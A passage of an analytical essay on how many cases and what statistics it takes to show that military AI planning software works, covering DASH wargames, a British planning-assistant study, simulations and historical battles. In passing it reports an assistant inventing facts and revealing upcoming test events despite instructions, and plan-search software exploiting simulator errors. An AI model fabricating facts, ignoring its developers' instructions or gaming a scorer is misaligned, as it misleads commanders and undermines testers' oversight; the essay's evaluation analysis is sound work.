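Silent running can test the software's forecasts about operations that take place. If the software gives the commander's plan a 60% chance of success in each of 50 operations, about 30 should succeed. Analysts can also check whether the bridge was as lightly defended as the software predicted. Software that fails these tests probably shouldn't be giving advice. Passing them is encouraging, but good predictions about the commander's plans don't guarantee good predictions about the software's own plans, which may involve manoeuvres that nobody in that army has attempted.

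It also measures the baseline rate, which an ordinary record of advice lacks. In the example, commanders succeeded in 230 of 300 operations, or 77%. That rate goes out of date as the war changes, so comparing it with next year's results has all the problems of the depth-charge example.

A better use of the silent period is to prepare for the lottery. Every staff could start with the software running but its advice hidden, and the order in which staffs see the advice could then be drawn by lot. The software would keep running silently for the staffs still waiting, so the analyst could count how often they chose the AI's plan without seeing it.

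## How many cases would it take to demonstrate a given success rate?

Even a perfectly run lottery can mislead if it covers too few operations. In the example above, staffs with the software succeeded in 740 of 1,000 operations, and staffs without it succeeded in 700 of 1,000. The usual 95% margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 4 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 8 points. The number of operations a force needs depends on what it wants to show, and showing that the success rate is above some minimum takes the fewest.

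### A run without a failure

Suppose a force will use software only if its plans work at least 90% of the time. If the true success rate is R and the operations are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Software that works exactly 90% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row, so two successes prove very little. Its chance of succeeding 29 times in a row is only 4.7%. After 29 straight successes, either the true rate is above 90% or something quite unlikely has happened.

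To demonstrate a rate R at a confidence level C, the force needs a run long enough that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The last column of this table shows how many operations the force needs if one of them fails.

| Success rate to demonstrate (95% confidence) | Operations, no failures | Operations, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
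| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many cases. The number of cases also depends on the confidence level. Demonstrating a 90% success rate takes 44 straight successes at 99% confidence but only 7 at 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components.

A system with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 operations without a failure, so a force that insists on a perfect run will usually reject it.

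*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how engineers used this test on software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely when something went wrong. The software was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Everyone involved accepted that the simulator produced a representative mix of emergencies and that the testers could tell whether the software had responded correctly. An army would struggle to assemble a representative mix of cases for a decision-support AI, or to tell whether its responses were correct.

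Littlewood and Wright also think it would be very rash to act as if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 merely because 99% confidence sounds high. The confidence level is how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

The force must also decide in advance when the count begins. If the staff start again after every failure, they will eventually see a run of 29 successes, even if the software is bad. Software that works only 80% of the time would take about 3,200 operations on average to produce such a run. At the Iran campaign's pace of roughly 340 strikes a day, that would take less than ten days.

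### 45 successes in 50

Most real records contain some failures, and then it makes more sense to report a range. Suppose commanders follow the advice 50 times and succeed 45 times. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

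[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 successes in 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%. If commanders would have succeeded 85% of the time without the AI, the record can't show whether the operations went better or worse than that.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 82% to 98%. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages approximately follow a bell curve when there are enough cases. With few cases, it can give absurd results. For 50 successes in 50, it puts the true rate at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple formula for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred cases, and most military records of similar operations would be smaller.

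Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. For the earlier example of 270 successes in 300 cases, the interval is 86% to 93%.

### Telling 85% from 80%

It takes many more cases to show that the advice improves on what commanders would have done anyway, because the baseline is uncertain too. Suppose commanders succeed 80% of the time without the software and 85% with it. A trial could miss this gain by bad luck, and its chance of detecting a real gain is called its power. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of operations needed in each group is roughly

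(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

or about 1,800 in total. If the force somehow knew that the baseline was exactly 80%, about 470 operations with the software would do.

The number of operations needed depends heavily on the size of the gain. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes about 200 operations per group, while detecting a rise from 80% to 81% takes nearly 25,000. The lottery with 1,000 operations per group had about an even chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points, and it would have needed nearly 2,000 per group for an 80% chance. A small trial that finds no significant effect therefore doesn't show that the software is useless, because its confidence interval may still include gains that a general would value.

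### Failures too rare to test for

At the other extreme, some failures are so serious that they must almost never happen. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether testing could establish the failure rates required of software that, for example, controls an aircraft. One of their examples is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which is about one failure in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

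One possible way around the problem is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, removing bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions fail independently, each once in 1,000 cases, they should fail together only once in a million. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A military that used a second AI to check the first would face the same problem, particularly if both relied on the same target database.

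Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a matching conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the analyst starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n straight successes the chance that the next n operations all succeed is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is very close to one half. So 299 operations without a failure would justify only about even odds of getting through another 299. A clean record is good evidence about a future much shorter than the record itself, and weak evidence about a longer one.

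A plan for taking a hill doesn't need a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and testing can establish a 90% success rate with a manageable number of cases. Showing that mistakes like the one at Minab are rare takes far more. A force would need about 30,000 strikes in a row without mistaking a school or similar civilian building for a military target to show that it makes such mistakes no more than once in 10,000 strikes. That is more than twice the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 38 days of the Iran war. Even if Minab had been the only mistake of this kind among those 13,000, the record would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 2,700, and that conclusion would require checking all the other strikes.

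### Slow systems that are quick to test

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. Their aircraft example receives ten inputs a second, so even a tiny chance of error per input adds up over a flight. A system that receives one input a month can have a much higher chance of error per input and still meet the same target. Testers would need about 14 million tests to show that it does, which would take 16 days at a tenth of a second per test.

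Planning software could write thousands of plans overnight, while a battalion might ask for a few a week, but somebody has to decide whether each plan is correct. Butler and Finelli warn that judging the answers often makes a test take longer than the system's normal operation. The reactor's testers could tell whether it had shut down safely, but nobody knows whether a battle plan works until a unit carries it out.

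Experts could grade the plans instead. If three officers each spent an hour on every plan, grading 2,995 plans would take about 9,000 hours of work, which a large military could manage. But the officers would be judging whether the plans are viable, and could miss the same flaw in hundreds of them. A computer simulation is much faster, but it only shows that a plan works in the simulation.

### How far could self-driving cars drive their way to safety?

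Self-driving cars provide a test of these calculations, because statisticians did them before companies had collected much data. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To demonstrate a rate no higher than that, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

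Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles. Showing with 80% power that the rate was 20% lower than the human rate would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and known. The human rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that beat the average driver when the test began might no longer do so by the end.

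By June 2026 Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly the 2016 figure, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo and being hit by another car. Counting that death, regardless of fault, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo still does not have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

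Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the record on them is much more informative. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The insurance industry's research institute independently found 81% fewer per mile, using data from 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It takes far fewer miles to detect a difference that large than to detect one of 20%.

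The baseline is still open to dispute. Waymo reconstructs it from police reports and corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that this compares new cars with expensive sensors to a population that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly show the value of automatic braking. The insurers also found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, a difference that would not be visible in an average across cities. Waymo publishes separate figures only for cities where it has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison.

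Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving could not establish how often the cars would cause deaths before the public could ride in them. But large effects on common harms became measurable once thousands of cars were on the road. A military could learn about frequent, routine strikes in much the same way. The comparison is limited, though, because Waymo's cars drive similar streets every day and nobody is trying to make them crash.

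### Three hundred plans for the same problem

The formulas so far assume that each case provides separate evidence. Suppose software writes 6,000 plans for 20 battle problems, as in one real experiment, and evaluators judge 90% of them successful. If the plans were independent, the margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point. But the 300 plans for each problem involve the same terrain and enemy, so if the software misreads the map in one plan, it may make the same mistake in most of the others.

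Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would provide as much information. If n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group, then

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation is 0 if plans for the same problem are no more alike in their results than plans for different ones, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5,

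6,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5) ≈ 40

The interval around 90% is then roughly 77% to 96%, about as wide as for 45 successes in 50. Writing more plans for the same 20 problems would barely narrow it, because with this correlation the effective sample can never exceed 40. One plan for each of 80 different problems would give an effective sample twice as large as the 6,000 plans do.

Evaluators of language models understate the uncertainty in their results when they ask a model one question many times and count every answer as an independent case. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) avoids this mistake by resampling whole groups of related answers. The Wilson interval doesn't make this correction by itself.

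Operations in a real campaign are also correlated, because strikes on the same day share the weather, the intelligence and the state of the enemy's air defences. If the correlation between same-day strikes were only 0.1, the 13,000 strikes on Iran would provide as much evidence as about 370 independent ones.

The same correction increases the number of operations the lottery requires. If each staff carries out 50 operations and the correlation within a staff is 0.05, each group needs about 3,100 operations instead of 900. The force would then need about 62 staffs with the software and 62 without it. Few armies have that many comparable headquarters fighting at once.

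### The best of ten

Buyers usually compare several systems and choose the one with the highest score, which probably reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose ten companies each offer a system that works 80% of the time, and the army tests each system on 50 problems. On average, the highest score will be about 88%. The system with that score still works only 80% of the time, so an army that adopts it expecting 88% will be disappointed, even though nobody cheated.

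Selection weakens the zero-failure test too. Software that works 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of 29 straight successes, but if 20 such systems are tested, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. Littlewood and Wright make the same point about retesting a single system, which will eventually pass if its owners can retest it as often as they like.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new problems and report only the second score. If that is impossible, the analyst can require stronger evidence from each comparison. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, comparing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about two differences that look significant. The correction has to cover every comparison the army made, including those left out of the final report.

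### Records that go out of date

A record describes the software that produced it, and that software may no longer be in use. Suppose Maven used three language models over a year, and 90 of 100 operations succeeded with each. The combined record gives an interval of 86% to 93% for the success rate, but the current model's record alone gives 83% to 94%. Analysts could reasonably combine the records if the models behave alike, but they would have to check that they do. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a model could be replaced before it has much of a record.

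Repairing a fault also creates a new version of the software. Littlewood and Wright note that a fix may introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. Their method doesn't account for this danger, but it still requires a longer test when the software fails early. If the reactor software had failed on the 1,000th emergency, it would have had to handle another 5,635 without failing, compared with about 4,600 at the start. Starting again with the original requirement would ignore the evidence from the first test.

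Moving to another theatre changes the sample even if the software stays the same. Software with a good record in desert air strikes has no record in the jungle. Success can also lead the enemy to adapt, as U-boat crews did when they went back to crossing the Bay of Biscay underwater.

The overall success rate is slow to show such changes. Suppose the software has 270 successes in 300 operations, and the enemy then adapts so that only 12 of the next 20 succeed. The overall rate falls only from 90% to 88%. Yet the last 20 results are alarming, because software with a 90% success rate would do that badly in less than one in 1,000 sets of 20 operations. Commanders should therefore look at recent results separately. But a short recent record can reveal only a large drop. Detecting a small one takes more operations, and by then the enemy may have changed tactics again.

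### Decisions that come up once in a war

The decisions on which a commander most wants reliable advice may provide almost no cases. An army might launch three large offensives in a war, and no two would have the same objective, ground and enemy. If the software recommended the plan for each and all three succeeded, the zero-failure test would show at 95% confidence only that its success rate was above 37%. Five straight successes would raise this to 55%. Adding 1,000 successful strikes to the record would provide little further evidence about offensives.

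### What the analyst already believes

A Bayesian would reply that nobody starts from complete ignorance. The software may have done well in exercises, or it may use a planning method that armies have relied on for years. If this evidence is relevant, fewer new cases are needed.

Suppose an analyst wants to be 95% sure that plans work at least 90% of the time. If she starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, she needs 28 straight successes, almost as many as the zero-failure test requires. Someone who thinks the exercises were worth 20 straight successes in combat needs only 8 more. A sceptic who thinks the earlier evidence was worth one failure needs 44 straight successes.

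If all three then watch the software succeed 20 times in a row, they reach very different conclusions.

| Starting belief | Straight successes needed | Probability after 20 that the rate is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 20 straight successes | 8 | 99% |
| Every rate equally likely | 28 | 89% |
| Worth one failure | 44 | 66% |

The analysts disagree about how much the earlier evidence is worth, though none has made an arithmetic mistake, and the combat record is too short to settle the disagreement. For a success rate of around 90%, a few hundred operations would bring their estimates close together. An army could also make it harder for whoever wants to buy the software to exploit the disagreement, by having the analysts write down their starting beliefs before the trial and reporting the result under each.

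Analysts are most tempted to rely on prior evidence when disasters are rare, because testing alone can't provide enough cases, but nearly all the support for their conclusion then has to come from that prior evidence. To be 95% sure after 300 strikes without a disaster that the software causes one less than once in 10,000 strikes, an analyst would need prior evidence equivalent to about 29,700 more disaster-free strikes.

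## Can exercises, simulations and past battles stand in for war?

Much of the prior evidence about a new system comes from peacetime tests. An army can repeat an exercise as often as its budget allows and get results quickly, without combat deaths. But every test replaces part of the war with something easier to arrange, such as an expert's opinion of a plan or a scripted enemy. The value of a good result depends mostly on what the testers replaced.

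### Planning sprints in Las Vegas

The most widely quoted results for military planning software come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week US Air Force experiments that began in 2025. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers build tools in an unclassified office in Las Vegas with the air battle managers who will use them. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force divides their work into 52 decisions, and each of the first three experiments covered one of these, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

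According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers in DASH-1 went through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. The Air Force claimed that they worked seven times as fast with the software without making more mistakes. But people usually do better the second time they face a similar problem, so practice may account for some of the gain. The testers could have separated the two effects by having half the crews use the software first.

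DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a given target. In 45-minute simulations, crews could use Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber units as well as aircraft. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, said that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

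Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave DefenseScoop different figures, saying that recommendations came 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many. The two officers may have been measuring different things, but both reported that the software was much faster.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, a battle manager would need 100 hours to read 6,000 solutions. The software ranked its solutions, so the quality of the first few on each list matters far more than the total. The Air Force does not appear to have published a figure for that quality.

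The Air Force's official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". But Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of one that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

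Both descriptions can be true. If the human plans had many mistakes, software could match the humans and still propose many plans that would fail. About 70% of one company's recommendations were viable and valid. At that rate, 6,000 recommendations would include about 1,800 bad ones. Claude said the errors were subtle, which makes them harder for a busy officer to catch.

Ohlund said that fixing one algorithm would have raised that company's figure above 90%. This is encouraging, since the developers had only two weeks to write the code. But the estimate is for problems they had already seen the software fail on, and the repaired version might make other mistakes on new problems.

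### 97% against 48%

In DASH-3, held in the autumn of 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of them viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

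Ohlund acknowledged the limits of this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, which was mostly in air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. So the 48% figure doesn't measure how often Air Force planners produce a viable plan in their usual work.

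The participants also had to absorb about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and they often forgot or misremembered it under the stress that the organisers deliberately imposed. This part of the comparison seems fair, because war is stressful too and software that stores every missile's range has a real advantage.

The preparation of the data was less fair. The company with the 97% score had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use. Neither the 19-minute nor the one-minute figure includes this work. In war, reports arrive all day in different formats, and someone would have to keep converting them. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of real performance data, so it did not show that the software can work with the real data.

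DASH-3 only partly included weather. The simulation could not fully represent airfield closures and delays, so staff announced them by hand. This made the exercise a weak test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up). But he said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that units can execute. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

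The 97% figure is also the score of the best of several tools, so it probably overstates how good that tool is. The Air Force does not appear to have published the other tools' scores, the number of plans, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. Evaluators who knew may have judged the software's plans more harshly, or may have been impressed by how thorough they looked.

Above all, nobody carried out any of the plans. It is still possible to work out what the ratings would imply under different assumptions. Suppose that plans judged unviable always fail, and that units carry out whatever plan they get. People's plans then succeed at most 48% of the time. For the software to do worse, its viable plans would have to succeed less than half as often as people's viable plans, because

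48 / 97 ≈ 0.49

That seems unlikely, so on these assumptions DASH-3 would be strong evidence for the software. But staffs normally check a plan and repair or discard it if it won't work. If they catch every unviable plan, units carry out only viable ones, and the ratings don't show whose viable plans succeed more often. The software's remaining advantage would then be the time it saves. The ratings therefore matter most for staffs too rushed to check plans, who would also be the least likely to notice the 3% of the software's plans that were bad.

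Expert ratings are also common elsewhere because they are easy to collect. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated 15 answers about air combat tactics from 1 to 5. Such ratings can show whether pilots find a language model's answers sensible, but not whether following those answers would keep a pilot from being shot down.

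### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which linked three decisions. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another chose the weapons, and a third built the course of action around them. Errors accumulate across these decisions, as they do across the steps from identifying a target to achieving the mission aim. If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 91% of the time.

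Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reports an account from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and completed five or six in that time with the tool. The team had also had a week of practice, during which the developers adapted the tools to its complaints. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis was still under way but early trends mirrored the previous successes.

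Another DASH followed in July. The testers compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' tools, measured how the work went in each trial, and changed the rules of engagement partway through. The design is sensible, but Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy. No full report on any of these experiments appears to be public, so the evidence is still mainly press releases and interviews.

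### Credible advice that did not help

Unlike DASH, a British study measured what happened after people received the advice. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested a planning assistant built on language models. They work for CAE, which makes military simulators, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

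Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, had to protect a sensitive site next to a waterway. They controlled a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. When a threat appeared on the map, participants had to send a unit to investigate. They then had to send whatever was needed to resolve it. For example, a suspicious figure near the fence might turn out to be a lost civilian, whom the guard could help to leave.

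The assistant used three language models, one to write an overall plan at the start, one to suggest the next step as events unfolded, and one to answer questions. Each participant did two sessions with 5 threats that came one at a time and two with 14 that could overlap, using the assistant in one session of each pair. The researchers varied the order of the sessions so that practice would not favour either condition, a precaution that DASH-1 seems to have lacked.

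| Average result | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, quiet session | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, busy session | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved, quiet session | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Threats resolved, busy session | 42.1% | 41.4% |

The assistant did not improve any of these results. The only statistically significant difference was in the busy sessions, where people investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats with the assistant than without it. Response times did not improve either.

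The reason may be that participants spent about a fifth of their time, as measured with an eye tracker, looking at the assistant's text, and so about a quarter less time watching the simulation. They asked the assistant few detailed questions, about one per session. Their trust in it, on a questionnaire scored out of 100, averaged 70 after the quiet sessions and 52.5 after the busy ones, in which they presumably needed help most.

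Yet the researchers judged the advice mostly credible, although they did not formally measure its accuracy. The assistant did make some things up. It placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and it told one user that more armed units were available when there was only one. Still, if the researchers had only graded its suggestions, as the Air Force did in DASH, the assistant might have seemed useful.

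Ten people are too few to support firm conclusions, and they were beginners doing a task that may have been too simple to need advice. The assistant did not know where any of the units were, its language models are now old, and a better display might have removed most of the distraction. The study is therefore poor evidence that planning assistants in general do harm, but much better evidence that testers have to measure results as well as the quality of the advice, because good advice does not always improve results.

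### How a simulation scores a plan

The participants' results in that study came from a simulation, and simulations can also score plans with no people involved. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. In its scenario, an enemy battalion of 16 platoons advances across Rådmansö, a peninsula near the town of Norrtälje, and the software must choose where to place the defenders.

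The map has 14 areas, called boxes, where fighting can happen. To score a plan, the program moves the defending platoons to their boxes and the enemy along its routes. When the two sides meet, the program determines whether each side is attacking or defending and how prepared it is, compares their strengths, and looks up the expected losses in a table from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. It repeats the lookup until one side is down to 30% strength, counts that side as eliminated, and moves the survivors on to the next fight.

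At the end, the program calculates a score, and lower is better:

score = enemy strength left + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

Suppose the enemy starts with a strength of 1.0 and the defenders with 0.5. Under one plan, the defenders eliminate the whole enemy force and finish with 0.3. The score is

0 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.06

Under another, 0.2 of the enemy force breaks through and the defenders finish with 0.1. The score is

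0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20

so the program prefers the first plan. The weights are a judgement about what matters. With these weights, stopping one more enemy platoon improves the score by 1.1 times its strength, and losing a defending platoon of equal strength costs only 0.2 times, so the program would sacrifice five platoons to stop one. A commander with no reserves might want a very different number.

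This score is not a probability of success. Other simulations estimate one by adding chance, such as using random numbers to decide whether each shot hits, and running the same plan many times. If the plan wins 800 of 1,000 runs, its simulated success rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Running it 100,000 times would cut the margin to about a quarter of a point. But the margin covers only random variation between runs. If the simulation makes the enemy's guns too inaccurate, more runs will narrow the margin without correcting the error.

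The Swedish simulation ignores terrain and weather when it calculates the result of a fight, and its enemy platoons keep to fixed routes however the battle is going. These simplifications are reasonable for what Schubert and colleagues set out to show, which was that software could generate and compare plans fast enough to help a commander. They would matter a great deal if someone cited the scores as evidence that the plans work.

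### Plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes

There are about two quintillion ways to place 16 different platoons in 14 boxes, so the program cannot try them all. It starts with 256 varied plans, alters or combines the better ones, and discards the worst as it finds improvements. For ten platoons, it tries about 4,500 plans in under eight minutes.

A search like this finds plans that score well, whether because the plans are good or because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulator treats a marsh as firm ground, and one possible plan in 100 gains a big advantage by driving tanks across it. A staff that thinks of three plans has about a 3% chance of including one of these. A program that tries 4,500 plans at random will include about 45, rank them at the top, and recommend driving into the marsh, even though the simulator is right about 99% of plans. A program that improves its plans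 as it goes is even more likely to recommend such a plan.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat demonstrated something similar in 1981, when he entered a space-battle game tournament with a fleet designed with the help of his program Eurisko. Other players built balanced fleets, but Lenat won with a large fleet of mostly slow, heavily armed ships. The organisers changed the rules for the following year to reward mobility, and he won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest. Both fleets were excellent choices under the game's rules, but few admirals would treat them as a guide to real combat.

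The fixed enemy in the Swedish study could have an effect similar to the marsh's. The program found that seven platoons could stop the 16 attackers. Its best plan put one infantry platoon forward to fight a delaying action and five together in the box where the decisive battle took place. Defenders can often stop a larger force, so the plan may be a good one. But the search could fit the defence to enemy routes and arrival times that never changed. The program sorted its results into 51 groups of similar plans, and only two of those groups contained a winning plan. A defence that works only in a few precise arrangements might well fail if the enemy took another road.

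Testers can reduce the problem by scoring the best plans again in a second simulator that makes different simplifications. They can also have a person or another program choose the enemy's moves after seeing where the defenders are. If the winning plan then drops from first place to 200th, it probably relied on a mistake in the first simulation. Officers should also review the plan, since most of them would notice the marsh.

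### Testing software on past battles

Past battles involved real enemies and have known results. To use one as a test, an evaluator gives the software what a commander knew on the morning of the battle, including his forces, orders, maps and intelligence about the enemy. The software then either forecasts how the commander's actual plan will turn out or recommends a plan of its own.

We can check the software's forecast against the result of a past battle, but not its recommendation. Suppose a general attacked across a river at dawn and failed, and the software recommends going round by the north. Nobody tried that, so the result doesn't show whether it would have worked. Even if the software agreed with the general, it could still be wrong, because a better plan may have existed. Studying more battles does not remove this problem of untried plans.

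The accuracy of forecasts has to be judged against a baseline. If attackers won 65 of the 100 battles in the test, always predicting that the attacker wins is right 65% of the time, so software that scores 68% adds very little. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because commanders usually avoid attacks that look hopeless. Few such attacks appear in the historical record, but planning software may have to recognise one.

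A test based on a past battle must give the software only the information the commander had. Historians' maps show where the enemy's reserves were because historians have read both sides' archives, so a test built from such a map gives the software an advantage the commander lacked. Removing this hindsight is slow, because it affects even which hills and villages the historian chose to name.

Past battles are also harder to use for testing language models, which were probably trained on accounts of them. A model that recommends reinforcing the left flank at Gettysburg may be repeating what historians have written. Changing the names may not prevent this, since a model could identify the battle from the troop numbers and terrain. An evaluator can ask the model afterwards to identify the battle, or change an important fact, such as which flank the enemy's reserves are on, and see whether the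 advice changes. The best tests use battles that took place after the model's training data ends, or unpublished exercises, but there are far fewer of these.

In the CAE and Dstl study, the assistant had received the scenario files, which listed the coming threats, so that it could write a plan at the start. Some participants found that it would reveal the next event if they asked. The developers had noticed this earlier and instructed the assistant not to do it, but the instruction did not always work. Price and colleagues point out that a real system would not have such files. A model tested on a past battle has similar advance information if it was trained on accounts of that battle.

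### Dupuy's model and the German factor

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, made one of the best-known attempts to check a combat model against history, before these systems existed. His Quantified Judgment Model, described in *Numbers, Predictions and War* (1979), adds up the firepower of each side's weapons and multiplies the total by factors for terrain, weather, surprise, whether the side is attacking or defending, and other conditions. It predicts that the side with the higher adjusted total will win. Dupuy compared the model with dozens of Second World War engagements, many of them in Italy, and judged the actual results by casualties, ground gained and whether each side accomplished its mission.

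The Germans kept doing better than the model predicted. Dupuy concluded that German units were roughly 20% more effective than comparable British and American ones, and he added a factor for this. Suppose the model gives the Americans an advantage of 1.1 to 1 in a battle they narrowly lost. Multiplying the German total by 1.2 gives the Germans an advantage of about 1.09 to 1, which matches the actual result.

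Dupuy derived the factor from battle results. The Germans may really have fought better, as many historians think, but if an analyst can adjust the rating of each army's quality after seeing who won, agreement with those battles is weak evidence for the model. To test the model, the analyst has to set the factor using some battles and then predict others. The historian John Sloan Brown also argued in 1986 that Dupuy's sample had matched unusually good German divisions against more ordinary American ones. If so, the factor would partly measure how Dupuy chose the battles.

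Dupuy forecast American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War before the ground war began, and like most other forecasters he expected many more than there were. His error shows why a model that fits battles in Italy well might not work for Kuwait, where the quality of the enemy was one of the unknowns. It does not refute the model, because this was only one war, against an army that largely gave up.

### From the test to the war

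A test result can carry over even if the test had a different mix of situations from the war, as long as the tester knows both mixes. Suppose software succeeds in 95% of routine problems and 60% of complex ones. An exercise with 70% routine problems gives an overall success rate of 84.5%. If only 40% of the problems in the war are routine, the expected rate is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

This correction assumes that the software does as well on each kind of problem in war as it did in the test. It also can't account for situations the exercise left out, such as a day when the enemy jams every satellite link.

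The rates might differ partly because of the quality of the data. The best DASH-3 tool worked from material that people had carefully prepared, whereas the target database still listed the school in Minab as a military facility years after it had become a school. Testers could plant mistakes like this and count how often the software or the crew detects them. They could also delay some reports and remove others. A tool whose success rate falls from 95% to 90% in these tests is probably more useful in war than one whose rate falls from 98% to 60%.

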